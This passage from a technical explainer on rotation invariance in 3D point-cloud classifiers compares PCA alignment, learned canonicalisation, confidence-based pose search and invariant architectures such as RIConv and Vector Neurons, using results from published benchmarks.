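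The ScanObjectNN result is the more surprising, since real scans have holes, noise and background points that distort the covariance matrix. However, those tests rotated the recorded points, so a rotated copy had the same holes as the original. When a real car turns in front of a fixed scanner, the scanned points spread most along its width when seen from behind and along its length when seen from the side, so PCA would give the two views poses 90° apart. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that PCA alignment makes a network as sensitive to noise as built-in invariance does.

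### Fixing the signs from the shape

A single pose would avoid the extra computation. Bezick, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization*, choose one by sorting the axes and then using the object's asymmetry to settle the signs. In the simplest version, they compute for each of the first two axes

$$\phi(e_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}\big((p_i - \bar p)\cdot e_k\big),$$

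which is the number of points on the positive side minus the number on the negative side. If the result is negative, they reverse the axis. The right-hand rule then determines the third axis, so that no mirror image can occur.

Along the dart's first axis, one point lies on the nose side and three on the other, so the nose always ends up at −3. Bezick and colleagues prove that the final pose is exactly invariant to rotation and translation if the three eigenvalues all differ and $\phi$ is nonzero for both of the first two axes. The dart fails the second condition because its wings match, so $\phi(e_2) = 0$.

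Bezick and colleagues consider such cases rare, since real point clouds have enough asymmetry and noise to avoid an exact tie. But when noise breaks the tie, the direction of the axis is random. A car's width is its second-largest dimension, so its second axis runs from left to right, and its two sides are nearly identical. If noise reverses that axis, the right-hand rule also reverses the vertical one, and the car ends up upside down. People, chairs and airplanes also have matching left and right halves. A better rule for such objects would use the scores to set the directions of the two most lopsided axes and the right-hand rule to set the third.

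The method worked in the setting Bezick and colleagues built it for, where a robot views a workspace from a changed camera position. They recorded two real tabletop scenes from several viewpoints and measured the average distance from each view's points to the nearest points in the original view. Alignment reduced this distance from 67.6 to 4.6 mm in one scene and from 24.2 to 3.4 mm in the other. Part of the gain comes from centring, because several viewpoints differed only by a shift of 20 to 50 mm. It probably also helped that they had removed the background and that a table with several objects on it is rarely symmetric.

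### Why no rule is free of jumps

The sudden 90° turn of the dart might look like a defect of PCA that a cleverer rule could avoid. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no rule can. They define a canonicalisation as a function $y$ with two properties: $y(P)$ is a rotated copy of $P$, and $y(RP) = y(P)$ for every rotation $R$. It is continuous if a small enough change in the points always causes only a small change in the canonical pose. For clouds of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, they show that

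$$\text{no continuous canonicalisation for } \mathrm{SO}(d) \text{ exists if } n \ge d \ge 2.$$

In three dimensions, the theorem shows that no continuous rule can normalise rotation for clouds of three or more points. It covers rules that apply to every possible cloud, including degenerate ones with all points on a line or at the centre. A continuous rule does exist when there are fewer points than dimensions. For translation, centring is a continuous rule that works for any number of points.

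For example, suppose a rule turns each object in the plane until its first point lies on the positive x-axis. If that point passes very close to the centre, its direction swings through almost 180°, and the rule turns the whole object by the same angle. At the centre, the point has no direction. A rule based on another point or a combination of points would have the same problem for other arrangements of the points. The proof reduces the general case to two points in the plane and uses homology, a tool from topology, to show that no continuous rule can pick one pose from every family of rotated copies.

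The paper also proves that if the canonicalisation jumps, the scores of some continuous networks jump with it, so a slight change in the input can completely change the output. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or that it must happen to a particular network. For example, a classifier that recognises the dart in both poses gives the right answer on either side of the jump.

Noise, missing points and differences in sampling can make the PCA pose jump. Rotation itself never does, because it leaves the eigenvalues and the asymmetry scores unchanged, so testing PCA alignment only with rotated copies of clean objects will not reveal the problem. A more useful test adds slight noise to each object, recomputes the pose and records the angle between the old and new poses. If the angle is more than a few degrees, the object is close to a jump.

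Using several poses removes some jumps but not all. When both wing tips of the wide dart move outwards, the first two axes swap. This changes the sorted set of 4 poses but barely changes the full set of 24, which already contains both orders. But when only one tip moves forward, all 24 poses turn by 30° together. Dym and colleagues prove that, in the plane, averaging over any finite set of equally weighted poses does not preserve continuity, and they conjecture the same for higher dimensions.

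Their remedy is to weight the poses so that a pose's weight falls to zero before the pose changes abruptly. In three dimensions, their construction needs at most $n(n-1)$ poses, which is just over a million for 1,024 points. This proves that continuity is possible, but the construction is too large for a practical classifier.

### Aligning only the yaw

When the data have a reliable upright axis, rotating objects freely in three dimensions discards that information. It is enough to compute the $2 \times 2$ covariance matrix of the x and y coordinates and rotate about z by $-\psi$, using the formula from the dart example. Sorting the two horizontal axes leaves two possible poses, half a turn apart, compared with four in the full method. Heights don't change, so a person on the floor stays on the floor.

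uCO3D, the video collection behind Every9D-22M, uses PCA in this way to set the heading of its gravity-aligned scenes. Sommer and colleagues point out that this heading has no fixed relation to an object's front. This doesn't matter for yaw invariance as long as the same object always gets the same heading.

Yaw alignment is sensitive to tilt, because a leaning object spreads out in the direction of its lean. Model a person as a box 1.75 m high, 0.45 m wide and 0.25 m deep. The variance of a uniform box along one side is the squared length divided by 12, so the variances are 0.255, 0.017 and 0.005 square metres. If the person leans forward by an angle $\alpha$, the horizontal variance from front to back becomes

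$$0.005\cos^2\alpha + 0.255\sin^2\alpha.$$

At leans above about 12.5°, this exceeds the variance across the shoulders, and the computed heading turns by 90°. The sidewalk robot's specification allows leans of up to 15°, so this error could occur within specification. Levelling the data with an inertial sensor first would prevent it for people standing upright on a slope, but not for people bending forward.

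The impossibility theorem also applies in the plane, so every yaw alignment is discontinuous somewhere. Training with random yaw is simpler and already removes nearly all of the accuracy loss under yaw. For upright objects, alignment is mainly worthwhile if the application needs exact invariance or if training data are too scarce for the classifier to learn every heading.

### Learning to predict the pose

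PCA considers only how the points spread. A neural network could instead learn which way up a chair belongs. In the general scheme, a canonicalisation network $c$ predicts the rotation $c(P)$ that has turned the object, and the classifier $f$ receives the object with that rotation undone:

$$f\big(c(P)^{-1} P\big).$$

As with the T-Net, the result is invariant if the prediction rotates with the object, so that $c(RP) = R\,c(P)$. An ordinary network does not guarantee this, so the canonicalisation network has to be equivariant by design. It can still be very small because it doesn't have to classify anything.

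van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025), in *CP²*, tested this scheme on ModelNet40 with classifiers that had trained only on unrotated objects and whose weights stayed fixed. Their canonicalisation network has about 1,300 parameters, compared with 1.8 million in DGCNN. It needs no class labels. Training shows it objects in their standard pose and penalises it for predicting any rotation other than none. The table compares it with retraining on random rotations, with accuracies in percent.

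| Classifier | Unrotated test | Any rotation |
|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| DGCNN, retrained on random rotations | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| DGCNN with canonicalisation network | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| PointNet | 87.5 | 8.7 |
| PointNet, retrained on random rotations | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| PointNet with canonicalisation network | 62.1 | 62.1 |

The small network matched retraining for DGCNN and beat it for PointNet. It also gave almost the same accuracy on rotated and unrotated objects, as an equivariant network should. However, canonicalisation lowered accuracy on unrotated objects by 5.6 points for DGCNN and 25.4 for PointNet (first column). This is probably because the predicted pose is consistent for each object but often differs from the pose in which the classifier learned that category. PointNet, which works directly on coordinates, tolerates such differences less well. Training the classifier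 on the predicted poses should recover some of the lost accuracy, but its weights would then no longer be fixed.

CP² combines canonicalisation with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled objects that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each of them, compute a score that is high when the classifier gives the true class a low probability.
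3. Find the threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new object, return every class whose score is within the threshold.

If the new objects come from the same source as those set aside, the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 95%. A poor classifier can satisfy this guarantee by returning very large sets. On rotated objects, the sets for plain DGCNN averaged 36.2 of the 40 classes, which makes them almost useless. The average was 2.3 with the canonicalisation network and 1.6 with retraining on random rotations.

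The 95% is an average over objects and rotations, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer for one particular object holds under every rotation. It can also fail to hold when conditions change after calibration. In image experiments, van der Linden and colleagues calibrated on rotations in steps of 90° or 45° and then tested on arbitrary angles. Coverage dropped below its target as the new angles became more common. They also note that errors in the canonicalisation network affect every later step.

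### How well current models estimate orientation

An object's orientation is harder for a model to tell from everyday photographs than from ModelNet40's CAD models. Every9D-22M provides this harder test, with pose labels for 22.8 million video frames.

To make their aligned dataset, Sommer and colleagues grouped similar-looking videos and labelled one reference object per group by hand, about 1,000 in all. Software then reconstructed every other object in 3D and rotated it to match the reference in shape and appearance. People checked each result from three sides, accepted 74.9% and discarded 18.1% because of poor reconstructions. The remaining 7.0% still had a wrong pose after two rounds. The human work took 199 hours, which is realistic for aligning a training set, but nobody checks the poses once a classifier is in use.

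Without human checks, accuracy is much lower. The table gives the share of Every9D-22M test images where a model's estimated orientation was within 30° of the label. In the second column, orientations that are equivalent because of an object's symmetry also count as correct.

| Model | Within 30° | Within 30°, allowing for symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| WildDet3D | 12.4% | 33.5% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 23.8% | 46.1% |
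| SAM3D | 23.6% | 47.4% |
| Sommer and colleagues' own model | 38.2% | 61.4% |

Even the best model was off by more than 30° on almost four in ten images. If most inputs were already upright, correcting them with such a model would hurt a classifier that needs objects within 15° of upright. These models estimate orientation from a single image, in some cases with depth, and cover hundreds of categories. A point cloud system for ten kinds of street objects has an easier task, so its developer should measure the pose error on those objects before relying on pose correction.

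A pose estimator can fail on the unusual orientations it is supposed to correct if its training images rarely show them. Most photographs show objects from the side at about eye level. Sommer and colleagues trained their model on ImageNet3D, a collection dominated by such views. It scored 64.2% on that collection but only 10.0% on HANDAL, a set of hand-held tools seen from many more directions.

Symmetry can leave an object's standard pose undefined, as well as making it harder to estimate accurately. *Orient Anything V2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a probability for each of 360 headings, allowing for objects with none, one, two or four equally good fronts. A rectangular table then gets two peaks half a turn apart, and a ball gets a flat curve. This output is more useful for normalisation than a single angle, because a system can classify the object once for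 each peak and combine the results. The model's accuracy within 30° ranged from 43% to 73% on five datasets of real images.

### Searching for the pose a classifier prefers

Sometimes a developer can neither retrain a classifier nor look inside it, for example when it runs on another company's server and returns only class probabilities. Park and Park designed their search for the most confident pose, called CANDO, for this case. If $g_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ and $\theta$ is the rotation vector, the confidence is

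$$J(\theta) = \max_c\, g_c(R_\theta P),$$

and CANDO selects the tried rotation with the highest value of $J(\theta) - \lambda\|\theta\|$. The second term is a penalty on large rotations, and the unrotated object is always among the candidates. For part segmentation, $J$ is the average of the highest probabilities over all points.

If the search covered every rotation and the penalty were zero, the method would be exactly invariant, since an object and its rotated copy have the same set of possible poses. In practice, it tries a few hundred rotations. On ModelNet40, Park and Park allowed 240 classifications per object. The search uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which draws about ten rotations from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by confidence, moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, and repeats.

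A broad search is necessary because confidence usually has several peaks. Following the gradient of $J$ uphill often ends at a minor peak, and it requires access to the inside of the network. The table shows results for frozen PointNet++ models. The objects had arbitrary rotations, while the S3DIS rooms had only been tilted.

| Method | ShapeNetPart (mIoU) | S3DIS (mIoU) | ModelNet40 (accuracy) |
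|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.128 |
| PCA | 0.237 | 0.047 | 0.221 |
| PCA, signs chosen by confidence | 0.293 | 0.047 | 0.260 |
| Gradient search | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.149 |
| CANDO | 0.606 | 0.523 | 0.354 |
| Best pose according to the labels | 0.845 | 0.752 | 0.861 |

PCA scores 0.047 on S3DIS, far worse than no correction. It ignores gravity and orders axes by spread, so it can put the floor of a room where the training data had a wall. The models had also never trained on PCA poses, so PCA works poorly when added after training. This explains why it reaches 22% on ModelNet40 here but over 90% in the work of Li and colleagues, who applied it in both training and testing.

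In the main ModelNet40 experiment, which used slightly different search settings, CANDO raised PointNet++'s accuracy from 0.125 to 0.340. Using the labels to choose the best pose gave 0.861, so the search recovered 29% of the possible gain. For PointNeXt-S, it raised accuracy from 0.160 to 0.480, or 42% of the possible gain. PointNet++ still misclassified two in three objects, and PointNeXt-S about half. Anyone who can retrain the classifier has much better options.

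Classification gains less than segmentation because a classifier's confidence is less reliable. A segmentation model gives a probability for each of thousands of points, and a wrong pose lowers many of them, whereas a classifier gives one probability for the whole object, which can be high even when the class is wrong. Across poses, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.31 for PointNet++ on ModelNet40.

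Overconfidence also makes the search less accurate on objects that are already upright. Without the penalty, CANDO lowered accuracy on these objects by 23 points, and with $\lambda = 0.08$ it still lowered it by 5. The recovery figure of 0.340 comes from the version without the penalty, so it goes with the 23-point loss. In tests on segmentation and classification, the penalty improved results for small and moderate rotations but began to worsen them somewhere between 60° and 90°. The penalty therefore suits a model that has to withstand small tilts.

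Noise causes similar damage. Park and Park ran CANDO on the corrupted objects of ModelNet-C, where accuracy rose by 5.5 points under small rotations but fell by 5.4 under jitter and by 9.3 when stray points surrounded the object. Averaged over all seven kinds of corruption, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, because the search found rotations that made the classifier more certain but not more accurate. Part segmentation improved by an average of 0.002 mIoU, so this harm is largely specific to classification.

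Ambiguous shapes are another source of errors. In part segmentation under arbitrary rotation, mIoU rose by 0.38 for tables and 0.35 for chairs, but fell by 0.16 for guitars and 0.10 for rockets. Overall, results improved noticeably for 63% of the shapes and got worse for 26%.

When the direction of gravity is known, restricting the search to yaw helps. Park and Park try 16 headings and refine the best one. On ShapeNetPart, this recovered 76% of the possible gain for PointNet++, compared with 51% under arbitrary rotation. The gain is negligible for a model trained with random yaw, because yaw rotation reduces its accuracy only slightly.

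The search is worth using only if enough inputs are rotated. Park and Park also tried accepting a new pose only if it raised the confidence by a set margin. With the largest margin, 0.2, classification accuracy fell by 2.5 points on upright objects and rose by 13.2 on mildly rotated ones. If an application receives only these two kinds, the search raises overall accuracy when more than about 16% of the objects are rotated. Most objects on a sidewalk stand nearly upright, so the robot's developer would need to measure how many are rotated before using the search.

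## Networks that are invariant by design, and what they cost

The architecture of some networks makes them exactly invariant to rotation, whatever their training data. They do this without putting the whole object into a canonical pose. RIConv uses only distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged. Vector Neurons use features that rotate with the object, then cancel the rotation at the end.

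### Distances and angles in place of coordinates

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning*, introduced RIConv as a convolution, a layer that computes the features of a point from the points around it. The layer has five steps:

1. Select reference points spread evenly over the object.
2. For each reference point $p$, find its nearest neighbours and their average position $m$.
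3. Describe each neighbour $x$ by four numbers: its distances $d_0$ to $p$ and $d_1$ to $m$, and the angles $\alpha_0$ at $p$ and $\alpha_1$ at $m$ in the triangle that the three points form.
4. Feed these numbers into a small perceptron, the same one for every neighbour.
5. Cut the neighbourhood into slices along the line from $p$ to $m$, keep the largest value of each feature within a slice, and combine the slices with learned weights.

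The slices turn with the object, so the order they give the unordered points stays the same under rotation. The classifier stacks three such layers, with 256, 128 and 64 reference points and neighbourhoods of 64, 32 and 16 points. If $p$ and $m$ coincide, the line between them has no direction, so the layer uses the neighbour farthest from $p$ in place of $m$.

Take $p = (0,0,0)$, $m = (3,0,0)$ and $x = (3,4,0)$. The distances are $d_0 = 5$ and $d_1 = 4$, and the angles are 53.1° and 90°. A yaw of 30° leaves $p$ in place and moves $m$ to $(2.60, 1.50, 0)$ and $x$ to $(0.60, 4.96, 0)$. All six coordinates of $m$ and $x$ except the heights are different, but

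$$d_0 = \sqrt{0.60^2 + 4.96^2} \approx 5, \qquad d_1 = \sqrt{(0.60-2.60)^2 + (4.96-1.50)^2} \approx 4,$$

$$\cos\alpha_0 = \frac{2.60 \times 0.60 + 1.50 \times 4.96}{3 \times 5} \approx 0.6,$$

which again gives 53.1°. The same holds for any tilt, because a rotation preserves all three sides of the triangle and the sides determine its angles.

On ModelNet40, RIConv reached 86.5% accuracy under z/z and 86.4% under both SO(3)/SO(3) and z/SO(3). It has 0.7 million weights, compared with PointNet's 3.5 million. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network without built-in invariance needs more weights to memorise objects in many orientations.

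### What the four numbers leave out

The four numbers fix the shape of the triangle but not its rotation about the line through $p$ and $m$, so the neighbour $x$ could be anywhere on a circle around that line. Suppose four neighbours form a cross around the line, in two opposite pairs. Turning one pair about the line until it almost meets the other flattens the cross into a narrow X. The average position $m$ does not move, so none of the sixteen numbers changes. Neighbourhoods around other reference points overlap with this one and recover part of the missing information.

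Invariant networks can also lose the relative orientation of an object's parts. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that describing each part relative to its own surroundings makes two copies of the part look the same even if they face different ways. This helps a network recognise a chair leg at any angle, but the combined descriptions don't include how the leg is turned relative to other parts. RIConv's later layers measure distances between widely spaced points, so they capture how far a wing is from the tail, but not fully how the wing is turned.

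Melnyk, Robinson and colleagues write in *TetraSphere* (2022) that a later design, PaRI-Conv, addresses this loss by also encoding each point's pose within its neighbourhood. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe another remedy, in which the network converts directions exactly from one part's coordinate system to the next.

RIConv also gives mirror images, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, the same scores, because reflection preserves the distances and angles it uses. This matters only if an object and its mirror image belong to different classes.

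### Features that turn with the object

*Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) replaces ordinary neurons, which each output one number, with neurons that each output a vector with x, y and z components. A layer's features for one point then form a $C \times 3$ matrix $V$, with one vector per row. Rotating the object by $R$ should rotate every row, which turns $V$ into $VR^\top$.

A linear layer multiplies $V$ by a matrix $W$ of learned weights. For a rotated input,

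$$W(VR^\top) = (WV)R^\top,$$

so rotating before the layer gives the same result as rotating after it. This works because $W$ only mixes whole vectors with one another, while $R^\top$ only mixes the x, y and z components within each vector. An ordinary linear layer also adds a constant, called a bias, but Vector Neurons have to omit it. A constant vector would keep pointing in the same direction while everything else turned.

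The usual nonlinear function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Applied to each component separately, it would depend on the coordinate axes. Litany and colleagues instead compute two vectors from the input, a feature $q = WV$ and a direction $k = UV$, where $W$ and $U$ are learned rows of weights. The output is

$$v' = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q \cdot k \ge 0, \\[4pt] q - \dfrac{q \cdot k}{\|k\|^2}\,k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

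If $q$ points away from $k$, the layer removes the part of $q$ that lies along $k$ and keeps the rest. For example, $q = (3, -2, 0)$ and $k = (0, 1, 0)$ have inner product −2, so the output is $(3, 0, 0)$. After a yaw of 90°, $q$ is $(2, 3, 0)$ and $k$ is $(-1, 0, 0)$. Their inner product is still −2, and the output is $(0, 3, 0)$, which is the earlier output turned by 90°. An ordinary ReLU would also turn $(3, -2, 0)$ into $(3, 0, 0)$, but it would leave $(2, 3, 0)$ unchanged.

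Both $q$ and $k$ rotate with the object, so $(qR^\top)\cdot(kR^\top) = q \cdot k$ and the same case applies after any rotation $R$. Any linear combination of $q$ and $k$ also rotates with the object.

Averaging over points is already equivariant, but other parts of the network need similar changes. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from several training objects, can only use the lengths of the vectors, because the directions come from objects in different poses. PointNet processes each point separately, and a single point supplies only one vector, which a linear layer can stretch or reverse but not turn in a new direction. The Vector Neuron version therefore combines each point with its neighbours first.

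To classify the object, the network needs numbers that don't turn at all. Inner products supply them. If $V$ and $T$ are two tables of vectors that both turn with the object, then

$$(VR^\top)(TR^\top)^\top = V R^\top R\, T^\top = V T^\top.$$

Using $V$ for both tables would give $C^2$ numbers per point, while using only the lengths of the vectors would discard the angles between them. Litany and colleagues use a small Vector Neuron network to produce a table $T$ with three rows, which leaves $3C$ numbers. The three rows act as coordinate axes that turn with the object, a property that PointNet's T-Net lacks. Ordinary layers then compute the class scores from these numbers. *VN-Transformer* (2022) extends the approach to attention, in which a network learns how much weight each point should give to the others.

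The table shows how Litany and colleagues' versions of PointNet and DGCNN compare with the originals on ModelNet40, with accuracies in percent.

| Network | z/z | SO(3)/SO(3) | z/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9 | 74.7 | 19.6 |
| VN-PointNet | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| DGCNN | 90.3 | 88.6 | 33.8 |
| VN-DGCNN | 89.5 | 90.2 | 89.5 |

Making the network exactly invariant lowered accuracy on upright objects by only 0.8 percentage points for DGCNN but by 8.4 for PointNet. VN-DGCNN, the invariant version of DGCNN, was more accurate than an ordinary DGCNN trained on all rotations, but only by 1.6 points.

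Like RIConv, Vector Neurons cannot tell a shape from its mirror image. Melnyk and colleagues point out that the equations above use only $R^\top R = I$, which reflections also satisfy. In their tests on ScanObjectNN, VN-DGCNN's accuracy was identical with and without random reflections. They consider this useful for vehicles built for left-hand and right-hand traffic, which may belong to the same class.

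Invariant networks have shown encouraging results on real scans. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, which has shifted and incomplete objects, VN-DGCNN reached 77.9% accuracy when trained and tested with rotations about the vertical axis (z/z), just below DGCNN's 78.1%. When the test rotations were arbitrary (z/SO(3)), VN-DGCNN stayed at 77.9% while DGCNN fell to 16.1%. TetraSphere, which extends VN-DGCNN to four-dimensional vectors, reached up to 79.2%.

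### Ten networks in five domains

Chowdhury and colleagues compared, under the same conditions, five standard networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP and Point Transformer), three rotation-invariant ones (RIConv and its successors RIConv++ and RISurConv) and the two Vector Neuron networks. All three rotation-invariant networks rely on invariant features measured from local reference axes, and RISurConv adds attention.

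The objects came from ModelNet40, ShapeNet, ScanObjectNN, S3DIS and ABO (a collection of scanned products). Chowdhury and colleagues rotated them about each of three axes, added random noise to the coordinates, or removed the points hidden from a randomly placed camera. They applied each disturbance at five levels of severity.

Their main measure, drift, is the fall in similarity between an object's undisturbed embedding and its disturbed one as the disturbance grows. With $z(P)$ as the embedding of object $P$, the average drift over $n$ objects is

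$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\cos\big(z(P_i), z(P_i^{\text{ref}})\big) - \cos\big(z(P_i), z(P_i^{\text{max}})\big)\Big],$$

where "cos" stands for cosine similarity. For noise, the reference level has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the maximum 0.05, on objects scaled to a radius of 1. For rotation, the two levels are 80° and 120°.

The choice of 80° makes the rotation results harder to interpret. The standard training covered yaws up to about 80° but only 40° and 30° about the other axes, so the measure captures changes just beyond the training range only for yaw. A network whose features had already changed completely by 80° would show little further drift. PointNet's drift about one horizontal axis was negative (−0.210) because its embeddings were closer to the original at 120° than at 80°.

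Chowdhury and colleagues used one-sided paired t-tests to check whether the average drift was above zero for each combination of network, domain and disturbance. They chose the number of objects, between 217 and 740 per domain, to give an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.05. They also tested whether severity mattered and whether the networks differed. Because they didn't correct for the large number of tests, 250 for drift alone, a few of the smallest significant drifts could be due to chance.

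Under yaw on ModelNet40, average drift was not significantly different from zero for RIConv (−0.0003, p = 0.97) or RIConv++ (p = 0.76). The tests had at least a 97% chance of detecting a drift of 0.05. The Vector Neuron networks drifted by less than 0.0001 about every axis in every domain. PointMLP, the least affected of the standard networks, drifted by about 0.02 under yaw.

### The sensitivity to noise

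Noise reversed the ranking. The table gives the average drift under noise, where lower is better.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ShapeNet | ABO | ScanObjectNN | S3DIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| VN-PointNet | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DGCNN | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| VN-DGCNN | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| PointNet++ | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
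| PointMLP | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Point Transformer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| RIConv | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| RIConv++ | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| RISurConv | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The three rotation-invariant networks were among the most fragile in every domain except S3DIS, where the ranking was less clear. Accuracy fell along with similarity. Under the strongest noise, RIConv++ classified 30% of ModelNet40 objects correctly, compared with 85% for DGCNN.

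Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to local reference axes that are sensitive to noise, and RIConv's construction makes that plausible. On a flat surface, the neighbours surround $p$, so their average $m$ lies very close to it. If noise then moves $p$ by 0.05, the line from $p$ to $m$ can point in a completely different direction, which changes every neighbour's angles. Zhang and colleagues expected little harm when the two points coincide, because neighbours at the same distance should then have similar features, but that argument doesn't account for noise.

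PointNet++ isn't invariant but was about as fragile as the RIConv family, so invariance can't be the only cause of fragility. The Vector Neuron networks allow a fairer comparison, since each has a standard counterpart with a similar structure. They drifted more than their counterparts in nine of ten cases, the exception being VN-PointNet on S3DIS. The difference was often much smaller than for the RIConv family, so the added sensitivity to noise depends heavily on how a network achieves invariance.

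### PCA alignment on the same objects

To find out whether the drawback also arises outside the network, Chowdhury and colleagues aligned 300 ModelNet40 test objects by their principal axes before passing them to the trained networks. They ordered the axes by spread and set the signs from the asymmetry of the points. To avoid penalising the networks for unfamiliar poses, they ignored the trained output layer and assigned each object to the class with the most similar average embedding, computed from training objects aligned in the same way.

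Alignment made accuracy almost independent of rotation, but it reduced the five standard networks' average accuracy on undisturbed objects from 91.3% to 73.7%. PointNet's accuracy fell by 32 points and PointMLP's by only 4. Even at a yaw of 120°, where alignment should help, average accuracy was about 73% with alignment and 74% without it. Unlike the networks used by Li and colleagues, these had not been trained on aligned objects.

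Under the strongest noise, alignment lowered average accuracy from 68.3% to 52.7%. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that PCA brings the same fragility as built-in invariance, because noise also disturbs the principal axes. Their figures support this only weakly, since noise lowered accuracy by 23 points without alignment and by 21 points with it. Most of the loss from alignment was already present on clean objects.

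### Training for invariance

Chowdhury and colleagues then asked whether training could provide the robustness that the designs lacked. They retrained all ten networks on ModelNet40 with an added invariance loss, which penalises the network if an object's embedding changes when the object does. The total loss for an object $P$ of class $y$ is

$$L\big(f(P), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{k} \Big(1 - \cos\big(z(P),\, z(T_k P)\big)\Big),$$

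where $T_k P$ is a copy of the object with a random rotation, added noise or hidden points removed, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The rotations cover all of SO(3).

The test was ModelNet40-C, which includes 15 kinds of damage that Chowdhury and colleagues did not help design. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all kinds of damage and three training runs.

| Network | Ordinary training | With invariance loss |
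|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| PointNet++ | 77.3 | 82.3 |
| DGCNN | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| PointMLP | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Point Transformer | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| RIConv | 75.3 | 79.8 |
| RIConv++ | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| RISurConv | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| VN-PointNet | 57.8 | 60.7 |
| VN-DGCNN | 63.3 | 60.3 |

After this training, the best standard network and the best invariant one scored within 2.5 points of each other in every run. The best standard network was PointMLP in one run and PointNet++ in the other two, while RIConv++ was always in the top two. However, the gap was already small under ordinary training, where DGCNN led RIConv++ by only 1.5 points, because strong noise is a small part of this benchmark.

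The invariance loss helped RIConv++ much more under strong noise, raising its accuracy from 30% to 83%, almost level with the best standard networks. Most of its fragility therefore came from how it was trained. However, the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so it doesn't show how well the network would handle other kinds.

On ModelNet40-C, the gains were concentrated in the two kinds of damage that remove large parts of the surface, much as hiding points did in the training copies. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on simulated LiDAR scans and by 10.5 on occluded objects, averaged over the ten networks. It fell by 1.4 points on objects with added background points, although accuracy there was only 30%, which left the most room for improvement.

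A control experiment used the same altered copies as ordinary training data, without the invariance loss. Gains on LiDAR scans and occluded objects were slightly larger than with the invariance loss (17.0 and 12.3 points), but accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on rotated, sheared and distorted objects, compared with at most 1.3 points when the invariance loss was used. The altered copies therefore produced the gains, and the invariance loss limited the drops in accuracy.

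Two designs responded badly. RISurConv lost accuracy even on undamaged objects in all three runs. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to introducing the altered copies too early, and raising $\lambda$ gradually over the first ten passes fixed the problem in a separate run. The Vector Neuron networks ranked near the bottom with or without the loss. Melnyk and colleagues got better results for VN-DGCNN, but their network had trained on scans with the same flaws as the test scans. Most of the kinds of damage in ModelNet40-C are absent from training.

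### A deficit at every angle

The invariant networks should keep an advantage under rotation. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the five standard networks with the invariance loss and wider rotations, up to 270° in either direction about each axis. They then compared these networks and the two Vector Neuron networks with RIConv++, which they had also trained with the invariance loss, across 144 combinations of axis and angle. The table shows how many percentage points each network scored below RIConv++.

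| Network | Average deficit | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|
| PointMLP | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| VN-PointNet | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| DGCNN | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Point Transformer | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| VN-DGCNN | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| PointNet | 9.1 | 16.0 |
| PointNet++ | 10.4 | 13.3 |

The deficits of the standard networks hardly depended on the angle. PointNet++ trailed by 10.3 points without rotation and by 7.3 to 12.7 points across the full circle of yaw. Its training rotations were clustered at intervals of 30°, but the deficit was about the same between the clusters as within them, so the network had learned to handle angles it had not trained on.

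Training on a wider range of rotations thus removed the sensitivity to rotation but lowered accuracy overall. It also made DGCNN less robust to noise, lowering its accuracy under the strongest noise from 87.3% to 72.0%. Part of the accuracy deficit may come from short training, because a standard network must learn many poses in its 80 passes through the data, while an invariant network learns nothing new from rotated copies.

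Exact invariance didn't ensure high accuracy. Each Vector Neuron network had exactly the same accuracy at all 144 combinations, 87.3% for VN-PointNet and 84.3% for VN-DGCNN, but PointMLP had higher average accuracy than either.

RIConv++ was the most accurate, but its accuracy varied between 90.7% and 94.7%, so rotation changed the result for at least 12 of the 300 test objects. RIConv varied by a similar amount. Chowdhury and colleagues treat both networks as exactly invariant. The underlying distances and angles are invariant, so some other step must differ between runs, perhaps the selection of reference points. Anyone who needs an exact guarantee should therefore check that the finished program returns the same scores for rotated copies, as the Vector Neuron networks apparently did.

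### How far the benchmark's results extend

Chowdhury and colleagues used only ten classes per dataset, or seven for S3DIS, none of them symmetric, so their accuracies are not comparable with published results for all 40 ModelNet40 classes. They gave all networks the same training budget and note that carefully tuned versions would be more accurate. The findings about invariant designs are based on three networks of one family and two Vector Neuron networks.

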